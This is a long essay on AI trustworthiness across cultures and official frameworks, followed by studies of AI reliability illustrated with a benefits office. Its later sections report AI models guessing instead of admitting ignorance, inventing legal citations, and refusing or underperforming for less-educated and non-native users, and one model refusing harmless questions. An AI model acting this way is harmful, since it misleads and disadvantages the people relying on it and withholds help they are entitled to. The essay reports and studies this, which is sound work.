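Ubuntu is a moral philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, applies it to AI. He argues that Western thought made rationality the measure of a person, an idea that excluded many people from full status and still shapes how developers build AI. Ubuntu measures a person by relationships instead. According to Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, Mhlambi treats personhood as a state that people maintain by serving their community. They can lose it by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it.

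On this account, a bad automated decision does harm by damaging relationships. A wrongful refusal may put a mother and two children in a cousin's living room for a year, and error rates don't include the effects on the cousin. In BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, Mhlambi advises involving the community in building systems, making the benefits reach the people worst served, and putting people before profit when the two conflict. The office would have to consult claimants before buying the system, and after a mistake it would owe them more than the missing payments.

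Thaddeus Metz, in his chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), has a narrower target. He argues against programming AI to maximise utility, meaning to produce the greatest total balance of good over bad for everyone affected. He gives four reasons that he considers characteristic of African ethics, though not unique to it:

- **Dignity.** A self-driving car with two critically injured passengers should not run down a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time.
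- **Group rights.** An automated weapon should side with a small people resisting enslavement, even if the enslavers gain more than their victims lose.
- **Family first.** A household robot should save the family's mother before it saves a visitor.
- **Self-sacrifice.** A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit more from eating it.

The family principle doesn't permit a caseworker to favour her cousin. Metz calls it patently unjust for officials to use government money to benefit their families. The principle matters more for claimants. Suppose a claimant spent her savings on her mother's operation. A system that assesses each applicant as a separate economic unit might treat this as careless spending, although in Metz's view she did what a daughter should. The system could be accurate, consistent and open about its rule and still penalise her for helping her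 mother.

Neither author's view settles whether AI itself could be trustworthy. Metz treats AI systems as tools, and blames whoever knowingly let a car that doesn't stop for pedestrians onto the street. Wright reads Mhlambi as allowing that a machine might gain or lose personhood through its effects on a community. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what becomes of relational personhood when chatbots simulate social life without sharing in it. If personhood depends on sharing in social life, writing polite letters does not bring an AI system any closer to being a person.

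### Things held in trust: amanah and Indigenous accounts

The Arabic word *amanah* can mean both something placed in another's keeping and the faithfulness of the keeper. In the Qur'an (4:58), God commands believers to return what they hold in trust to those entitled to it, and to judge with justice when they judge between people. A benefits office judges claims and also holds things in trust, including public money set aside for people in need and claimants' payslips, medical letters and family histories.

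In the religious understanding of amanah, the keeper answers to God as well as to the owner, so a contract with a vendor cannot release him from his duty. An auditor who checked only how well the system sorts applications would miss that the vendor was using the payslips to develop products for other customers. For someone who thinks in terms of amanah, whether the office allows such use is a central question.

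In many Indigenous traditions, a keeper also answers to a wider group. Māori speak of *whakapapa*, the genealogy that connects people with their ancestors and their land, and of *kaitiakitanga*, a duty of guardianship. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) argues that mainstream AI ethics rests mainly on Western ideas of personhood and so fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples, values and identities.

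A Māori claimant's file may contain information about her relatives and home district, and her wider kin group may have a stake in that information. The office might then have to answer to that group as well as to her. It might also have to consider whether a flat in a distant city would separate her from family land. An inspector who checked each application separately for the four qualities would probably miss both issues.

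The point about files also applies to people who aren't Māori. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes privacy as one of the few topics on which writers have put Ubuntu to substantive use, because data about one person affects others. When the claimant ticks a consent box, she can't consent for the adult son whose wages appear in her application.

### Can a tradition tell us what people think now?

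A reading of the *Analects* is poor evidence of what a claimant in Chengdu expects from a government website. Sung concedes that her questions and answers may not have been those of the early Confucians, and she notes that xin is harder to practise where social norms are unclear. A word's origin is also weak evidence of what its speakers mean today. The modern Chinese word for "trustworthy", *kexin*, contains the old character, but the English word "virtue" comes from the Latin for "man", and few speakers think of manliness when they use it. To learn which of the older meanings survive, researchers have to ask people, as interviewers have begun to do. Taras and colleagues found that most variation in values lies within countries, so even a good answer for one group of speakers would not describe their whole country.

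Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, raises a similar objection to Ubuntu. He argues that its content is too vague to guide a developer, its meaning has changed over time (the famous saying became its standard description only in the early 1990s), and it is not an ethic shared by the whole continent. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not. Yilma also examined five African national AI strategies published in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contained values associated with Ubuntu, and it didn't use the name.

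The objection about vagueness is serious, though "fairness" is vague too, and developers have had to give it more exact meanings. The evidence from the strategies is weaker than it looks because, by Yilma's own account, the Mauritian drafters used Western countries' policies as their benchmark, and the Ghanaian strategy drew heavily on a continental blueprint that doesn't address AI ethics. The absence of Ubuntu may reflect the documents the drafters relied on rather than what Ghanaians or Mauritians value.

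Metz can avoid much of this objection because he doesn't claim that a society's technology should follow whatever most of its members believe. Majorities can be wrong, he says, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery. He draws on African thought because any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to offer outsiders. His chapter is therefore an argument about how to programme AI, which readers anywhere can accept or reject, and it shouldn't be read as a report on African public opinion.

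Interpretations also differ within a single tradition. Wee and Sung disagree over whether xin goes beyond verbal commitments, and Lai takes it to mean reliability in the *Analects*. If Lai is right, that use of the word has no obvious counterpart to Ryan's sharp distinction between trusting and relying. Afrika Techno Policy describes an African feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. For example, a housing office that valued family harmony above all might send a woman back to the relatives she had fled.

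Western philosophy also has a tradition of relational thinking. Baier put dependence between people at the centre of trust in 1986, and *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) draws on work about relational autonomy in moral philosophy as well as on Ubuntu. But *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* describes an objection from critics such as Abeba Birhane that analytic philosophers' relational frameworks still depend on a colonial idea of rationality. The article adds that these frameworks address individual actors inside Western institutions and presume an equality of status that often doesn't exist.

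Philosophers also disagree about how much of a tradition survives translation. Many African thinkers base human dignity on a vital force that comes from God, and others base it on membership of a community. Metz says his argument works whichever is true, which makes it easier for outsiders to accept. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz rejects metaphysical foundations in ethics while relying on some of his own, and asks whether he is rejecting only the African ones. If she is right, a version of Ubuntu that every AI ethicist can accept may have lost part of what made it distinctive.

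### Differences in concept and differences in emphasis

If people in a tradition would still find fault with an office that was fully reliable, transparent, impartial and accountable, they probably have a different concept of trustworthiness, not just a different emphasis among those four qualities.

Xin is largely compatible with contemporary accounts of trustworthiness, and Sung says that Confucians might well agree with those she discusses. An office that discloses who read the file and corrects false impressions meets a demanding standard of transparency, and O'Neill looks for much the same honesty. The main difference is that xin requires the office to give good evidence before the claimant asks for it. The office can also consider family obligations and remain impartial if it applies the same rule about supporting parents to everyone.

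Anshin is a different concept from trustworthiness because it is a state of the claimant, who may lack it however trustworthy the office is. It makes more sense as a second goal than as a rival definition of trustworthiness. Trust and assurance are also different concepts, but both exist in Japan and the United States. The Yamagishis' claim is about how much people in each country depend on one or the other.

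Ubuntu is harder to place, because philosophers disagree about whether a group has rights beyond those of its members, and Metz leaves that question open. If group rights reduce to individual ones, an office that treats every applicant properly has done all it should, and Ubuntu only shifts the emphasis. If they don't, the office could still wrong a community by scattering its members across the city, even if it decided each case correctly. Amanah and Māori guardianship go further, since they can make the office answerable to God, to ancestors or to people not yet born. None of these are applicants, so the office could not meet those duties just by handling applications better.

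## What do governments and standards bodies require of trustworthy AI?

Governments and international organisations have written definitions of trustworthy AI that developers and public offices can use without settling the philosophical disputes. Some of these definitions cover more than the people who use a system. For example, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts, ask that AI benefit future generations and take other living beings into account. But most of what the definitions cover concerns the system and the organisations that build and run it, and much of this falls under reliability, transparency, impartiality and accountability.

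### Three official lists

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Metzinger, wrote the EU guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements for it: respect for people's own choices, with humans overseeing the system; safety and technical soundness; protection of privacy and proper handling of data; transparency; fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination; benefit to society and the environment; and accountability.

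Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The text begins by defining five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders" but not "trustworthy".

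The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2023 with a framework for managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST takes several of its definitions, including the one for reliability, from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification by two international standards bodies.

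| | European Commission expert group (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | Accurate, reliable and reproducible results, with a fallback plan | Appropriate functioning in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Performance as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
| **Transparency** | Notice that AI is in use; explanations suited to the person; openness about data, system and business model | Notice that AI is in use; the factors behind a result, where feasible; enough information to challenge it | Information about the system and its outputs for the people who interact with it |
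| **Impartiality** | No unfair bias; access for disabled people; involvement of stakeholders | Non-discrimination, equality and fairness, among other rights | Attention to equality and equity; management of harmful bias |
| **Accountability** | Audits and accessible redress | Responsibility according to role; traceable records; risk management | Builds on transparency; stricter practices where harm could be severe |
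| **Status in late 2026** | Voluntary, with a self-assessment list | Political commitment without legal force | Guidance, under revision |

### The same word in different texts

NIST's definition of reliability covers only performance "under given conditions". If the vendor of the benefits office's system specifies typed payslips as its conditions of use, the system can meet this definition and still misread every handwritten payslip. NIST uses a second term, robustness, for maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, so an inspector would have to check both. The OECD's wording makes it harder for the vendor to exclude handwritten payslips, because their use in a benefits office is surely foreseeable.

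The EU group defined transparency most broadly because it included business models. A vendor who used claimants' payslips to develop other products would have to disclose that, and someone who thinks in terms of *amanah* would also want to know it. NIST asks organisations to consider the need to protect proprietary information when they increase transparency, and the vendor might cite that need as a reason not to disclose.

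The texts differ in how much they include under fairness. The OECD treats it broadly, listing it alongside freedom, dignity, social justice and labour rights, but doesn't define it closely. NIST concentrates on bias, which it traces to institutions, to data and algorithms, and to human thinking. It adds that a system can treat demographic groups evenly and still be unfair. For instance, the office might wrongly refuse citizens and immigrants equally often but have an upload page that blind claimants can't use. NIST also warns that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and advises organisations to take the differences into account, but it doesn't say which standard the office should adopt when its claimants disagree.

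The EU group's version of accountability would most help a claimant who loses her flat after a wrongful refusal, because it includes redress. Under the OECD's accountability principle, the office and the vendor should keep their data, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, and they should manage risks throughout the system's life. The OECD covers challenges to a result under transparency. A manager could therefore largely meet the accountability principle with good records and a risk plan, without paying claimants for the months they missed. NIST observes that the relationship between risk and accountability varies with culture and law, but does not elaborate. Liability law mostly determines who has to pay.

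### What is binding in late 2026

The expert group turned its guidelines into a checklist in July 2020, after a trial with volunteer organisations. Developers and offices fill it in themselves. The EU's AI Act then introduced binding rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classes certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. An AI system used by a benefits office in an EU city would probably count as high-risk. The Commission gives applying for a public benefit as an example of when people may find it hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged them.

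The office does not have to follow the high-risk rules yet, because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the site of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to a timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026). The Act's general application date did not change.

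The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which would help providers comply, and late national arrangements for checking compliance. Working out how to test whether a benefits system is accurate and fair had taken much longer than agreeing that it should be.

The same regulation made other changes that would affect the office:

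- **Training.** The Act had obliged organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, which is easier to satisfy with a short course that changes nothing about how caseworkers sign letters.
- **Checks for bias.** Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The European Union extended this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The office could look for a pattern of wrongful refusals in one ethnic group without relying on the vendor to do it.

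Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. She has a point about the high-risk requirements, since postponing an excessive demand doesn't make it reasonable. But sixteen months is a long time for claimants to go without the new protections. They can still use older laws, which the Commission believes provide some protection but not enough.

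The United States government is rewriting its definition of trustworthy AI. A notice now at the front of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions a July 2025 White House plan that told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

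In May 2024, less than fifteen months before the White House plan, the OECD revised its list in the opposite direction, adding text on misinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The United States is a member of the OECD, so its government has supported both lists.

The OECD principles have the widest formal support of the three texts. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them, including the EU. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and South Africa, also welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. However, welcoming a text is weaker than adhering to it, and the OECD has no African members. A group of just over 50 experts did the preparatory work for the text in four meetings.

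Language also limits what we can infer from such support. The OECD recognises only the English and French versions of its principles as official, while the European Commission offers its guidelines in 23 languages. If Japan or Colombia endorses the OECD principles, it has to find its own words for "trustworthy" and "fairness", and these may carry distinctions that the drafters never discussed. Similar lists of principles may also reflect borrowing rather than agreement, as the Mauritian strategy's use of Western policies suggests.

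### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do, yet the European Commission says it ensures "that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". One could therefore object that EU law treats acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness.

A risk can be acceptable to the people who weigh it on behalf of a whole city even when the system does not deserve the trust of those who bear most of that risk. Suppose 400 of the office's 10,000 applications contain handwritten payslips, and the system gets half of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. That makes 392 mistakes, an error rate just under 4%, which a regulator might accept in exchange for shorter queues. But for claimants with handwritten payslips, the system is no more accurate than a coin toss, and nobody asked them whether the shorter queues were worth it.

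Defenders of the Act can reply that the risk level only determines which duties apply. A careful benefits system and a careless one belong in the same class because the class depends on how a failure could harm claimants. The duties then address quality, for instance by requiring providers to look for bias and correct it. Defenders can also point out that a law has to protect claimants who distrust the office as well as those who trust it, and that inspectors can check a testing procedure far more easily than whether anyone's trust is warranted.

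These replies are fairly good. NIST's framework also uses both ideas without merging them. NIST says that trustworthiness can reduce risk, but that the decision to deploy a system also depends on costs and benefits. It adds that accuracy figures may be broken down by type of data, which would expose the problem with handwritten payslips.

The objection therefore weakens the Commission's slogan more than it weakens the rules. Managing risk can make a system more trustworthy, but a claimant can't infer from a system's legal status that it deserves her trust. For example, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it changed what providers had to do by August 2026 but didn't change how Europe's benefits systems sorted files.

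### Why these items?

Simion and Kelp object that a list doesn't explain why anything belongs on it, and this objection applies to all three official lists. Purves and colleagues add that the usual criteria also don't explain why an organisation that uses AI would be worthy of trust.

The missing explanation does little harm while everyone agrees on the items, but it matters when somebody wants to add or delete one, as the OECD and the White House both did. Purves and colleagues judge trustworthiness by competence and responsiveness to the morally important facts. On their account, the electricity a system uses has little to do with whether it deserves trust with a housing application, although it may be an excellent reason to buy a different system. Bias does matter, because it makes a system respond to the wrong facts. The account therefore gives a reason to keep checks for bias on the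 list, whichever party is in power, and to put environmental goals on another list.

An explanation would also help when items conflict. NIST concedes that measuring a tradeoff doesn't tell an organisation how to resolve it, and that the answer depends on the values at stake. An office that must choose between a dozen readable rules and a more accurate model that nobody can explain will find support for both options in NIST's list, but no way to decide between them. NIST also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, yet it accepts that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting. The office would need to know which weakness matters most before it could apply the weakest-characteristic rule.

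The characteristics on NIST's list are connected to some extent. Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness and form the base for the other characteristics. Accountability presupposes transparency, and people often need transparency to get a wrong result corrected. These links partly explain why the items belong together, but not why a system that has all of them deserves trust.

Lists also have a practical advantage. Mehrotra and colleagues note that compliance often gets responsible AI work started in companies, because a manager who can call it a legal requirement finds it easier to secure staff and money. But they also worry about "ethics washing", in which an organisation completes the procedure without addressing the underlying problem. The EU's self-assessment list is open to this because the manager who bought the benefits system may be the one who fills it in. Vendors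 also have an incentive to describe their products generously, since admitting a weakness costs them sales.

### What researchers study

Researchers and officials also differ in how often they use particular terms when writing about trustworthy AI, according to Mehrotra and colleagues' summary of a 2024 comparison by Toney and colleagues.

In a 2025 review, Mehrotra and colleagues examined which dimensions of the ISO/IEC specification research papers on trustworthy AI mention. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and found 235 full papers that used the word "trustworthiness". They kept 43 after excluding literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. Of these, 21 mentioned transparency, 12 each mentioned accountability and explainability, and three each mentioned reliability and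 safety.

Those figures contrast with NIST's framework, which treats reliability as the base for everything else. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the specification counts accuracy and robustness as separate dimensions, and "accuracy" was one of the most frequent words in the papers. Conferences on ethics and transparency will also attract papers on transparency, while engineers may publish their work on reliability elsewhere. Still, an official looking in this literature for help testing a benefits system would find much more about explaining its decisions than about whether it gives the same answer from one day to the next.

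Fairness is harder to compare because it is not among the ISO/IEC dimensions for which Mehrotra and colleagues report counts. Among the values that the papers aimed to promote, however, it came second, with 19 papers, behind transparency with 26. Classifying the papers also took considerable judgement. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of them, and their initial agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.62 out of a maximum of 1. It rose to 0.91 only after about two months of discussion and recoding.

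A more serious weakness is that the reviewers found no explicit attempt at verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system has the qualities in question, and validation means doing so under real conditions of use. The other nine papers most often used surveys, which record people's impressions of a system.

Even an office that checked everything would struggle to produce an overall score because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, there is no correct way to convert a given level of accuracy or explainability into an amount of trustworthiness. They want developers to say which qualities they measured, why they chose them and how they weighted them. If the vendor of the benefits system disclosed that it gave accuracy nine-tenths of the weight and appeals one-tenth, claimants could object to that weighting.

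## How reliable are AI systems, and for whom?

NIST treats reliability as the base for everything else on its list. A system can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. *Accuracy* is how often it gets the right result. *Consistency* is whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it stays accurate when conditions change. A reliable system also has to withhold an answer when a case is doubtful, which in the benefits office means sending the file to the "needs a closer look" pile.

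A system could be perfectly consistent by refusing everybody, or avoid wrongful refusals by sending every file for a closer look, which would save the staff no work. A high accuracy figure can also mislead if it describes a single step. Suppose each application takes ten steps, such as reading the payslip, converting weekly wages to monthly ones and comparing the total with the income limit. If the system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power), so roughly one file in four will contain a mistake. To get 97% of whole files right, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate at each step.

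Errors may not be independent, though. If the system failed at every step on the same 3% of files, say those with blurred photographs, it would process the other 97% without a mistake. The accuracy per step would be the same as before, but all the errors would affect the same few claimants, who would probably face them again if they reapplied.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy, consistency and robustness together. The Google researchers wrote tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The final test has 136 tasks, each in four slightly different versions, or 544 questions in all. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

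From those six tries, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right four times each, or 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 69% to 19%.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it during 2026, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual testers with pen and paper also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original versions right.

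Astra tended to fail the same questions every time, so its score fell only to 92% over 16 answers, from 97.8% on a single try. Independent errors would have lowered it to about 70%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An office that ran every application through its system twice could notice only the inconsistent errors.

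Small changes to a question also affected whether models answered correctly. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a task, it usually made them on only one of the four versions and got the other three right on every try. So if a vendor shows that its system reads three sample payslips perfectly, that is weak evidence that it will read a fourth correctly.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in images was easy for people but among the tasks where models were least accurate, while people struggled most with logical deductions that models almost always solved. A caseworker who checks the files she finds hard may therefore miss the ones the model got wrong. Giving the model longer to reason doesn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure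 rose by 42 points for mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 for vision tasks. The office could well still have trouble with handwritten payslips after an upgrade that made its system much better at arithmetic.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct, so they don't affect it.

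In late 2026, leading models' rates of guessing on hard questions ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra had the highest guessing rate of these four models, although it had the best score for consistency on easy questions.

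A model can have a low rate without being knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it often declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the highest of any model. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so even the model with the highest net score often guesses.

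The right model for the benefits office depends on its staffing. A system that knows less but admits when it doesn't know will put more files in the third pile. If caseworkers have time for that pile, claimants have good reason to prefer the cautious system, because waiting a week usually does less harm than being wrongly refused benefits. But the system is harmful if files sit there for months. A system can also be too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of its tries in *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered its score on the stricter measure from 67% to 63%.

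### Does everyone get the same quality?

These figures are all averages, but a claimant needs to know how well the system works for people like her. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examines one version of this question. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problems concerned sources, and 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy.

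In the EBU's study, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole range. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, and at that sample size chance would typically shift a true rate of 45% by no more than nine points either way. Language may not be the explanation either, because the EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages and that some journalists may have rated more strictly than others. The choice of assistant made a bigger difference, with significant problems in 30% of Perplexity's answers and 76% of Gemini's, though the assistants have changed a good deal since mid-2025. The clearest difference between languages was that answers in English were more likely to link to a source, which makes them easier to check.

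Government AI safety institutes have compared languages more directly, though they tested safeguards rather than accuracy. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes work by institutes and public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the EU and elsewhere. They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others were harmless. Human reviewers judged whether each response was safe and relevant.

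Acceptable responses averaged 85% for one model and 74% for the other. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, even in widely used ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, English results were worse than those in some other languages. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

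These results are weak evidence about current systems because the institutes ran most tests only once and the models are old. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) had already announced the exercise by February 2025. The finding about using AI to judge responses may stay relevant for longer. A third model, used as a judge, disagreed with the human reviewers on 19% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of the English ones. If an office used AI to check its AI system, the checks might therefore be least reliable for some of the claimants who most needed them.

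A system can also treat people differently when they all write in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English. The largest drop came when the user was both. Claude Opus refused to answer these less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with under 4% without a biography.

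Language models wrote many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that these may be caricatures and exaggerate the effect. The three models are now outdated, and the experiment can't show whether their successors do the same. But it exposed a gap in ordinary accuracy tests, which usually don't include information about who is asking. A claimant's covering letter may reveal her schooling and first language, neither of which should affect how well the system reads her payslip. The office could test this by submitting the same payslip with two different letters.

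### Language or place

Much of what a claimant needs to know is local, so a system can understand her language and still give her the wrong rules. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) separates language ability from knowledge of local law by testing three models on the EU's data protection law and Saudi Arabia's, in both English and Arabic. The models got 89% to 93% right on the EU law but 29% to 46% on the Saudi one. They invented citations in 38% to 53% of their answers about Saudi law, and in at most 8% of those about EU law.

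Switching language made little difference. One model did somewhat better in Arabic and the other two in English, with wide margins of error. A Saudi who asked in fluent English would have received much the same made-up answers as one who asked in Arabic. The paper attributes the gap between the laws to how much material about each the models saw in training. This seems likely, although the EU's law is unusually famous, and the models might have done badly on a less famous European law too.

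*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models with 1,042 questions. The best models did well on closed questions, but when they had to write a legal analysis, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The fluency and relevance of their answers did not indicate whether the facts were right. The study covered only one country, so it doesn't show that Colombians get worse answers than anyone else, and human experts had not yet validated the scoring of the written answers. It does show how an office could approve a system based on a multiple-choice test and then use it to write refusal letters that misstate the law.

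A model may also assume the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin about matters such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give only one answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Mandarin prompts. Without that instruction, they more often answered English prompts in general terms or by comparing countries.

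The prompts were bare phrases rather than real requests for help, so these percentages don't measure how often people are misled. But the pattern appeared in all seven models, and it would affect immigrants most. A woman in Toronto who asks a chatbot in Mandarin about housing support needs the rules for Toronto. The benefits office can avoid the problem in its own system by stating which city it serves, but it can't do that for the general chatbot she consults before deciding whether to apply. For this reason, Wang and Suresh want chatbots to ask where the user is or state which country's rules they are using.

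Some evidence suggests a wider pattern. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet. The relationship was modest, with income per head explaining 11% to 27% of the variation in errors, depending on the model. Predicting opinion is also a very different task from deciding claims, but the result fits the Saudi one because in both cases people get worse answers about places that probably provide less text for models to learn from.

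### Authority without evidence

An unreliable system is more dangerous to people who expect it to be right. Kapania and colleagues studied such expectations in India in 2022 through 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people. About 79% of survey respondents accepted decisions made by AI. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises the study as finding that users in India often treated AI's judgements as correct and safe, whatever the stakes. Kapania and colleagues used the term "AI authority" for AI's power to influence people's actions without adequate evidence of its capabilities. People had faith in AI and were grateful for it, forgave its errors, and sometimes blamed themselves when it failed.

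Many respondents in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) said that people saw public AI projects as a modern way to fix old inefficiencies in delivering services. AI also seemed neutral because it appeared to involve no humans. Someone who has dealt with a slow or biased official has good reason to hope that a machine will do better, but that hope is not evidence that the machine works.

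Both studies predate today's chatbots and may no longer describe Indian opinion. They still matter for the mechanism they describe, especially people's tendency to blame themselves for a system's errors. A claimant who thinks she was refused because she photographed her payslip badly won't appeal. Appeals correct only the errors that people challenge, so misplaced trust does most harm where a system makes the most errors. Such trust also hides those errors from any office that uses complaints to measure quality.

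CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States, like those in India, largely assumed that chatbot answers matched the sources they linked to. The BBC found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

### Do cultures value reliability differently?

There is little sign that countries disagree deeply about the value of reliability, but this conclusion is tentative because none of this research asked people in different countries how much they value it compared with other qualities. All three official lists include reliability, and the Science Council of Japan makes meeting safety goals a precondition for reassurance. Unreliability is the most common worry among users of Anthropic's Claude, cited by about 27%. Even the Indian findings suggest that people care about reliability, since some accept a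 system because they believe it is correct and safe.

The best evidence that people in some countries value reliability less is that they readily excuse errors that people elsewhere would not, but this difference may instead reflect what they are comparing the system with. A system that gets one application in ten wrong is worse than an office that gets one in fifty wrong, but better than an office that loses one file in five. Two claimants with the same values could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

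Culture seems to affect how a system should say that it can't or won't do something. Reviewers for Vij and colleagues noted that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. A reader used to blunter refusals could mistake such an answer for help. The system still has to decline when appropriate, but the wording that makes a refusal clear may have to vary.

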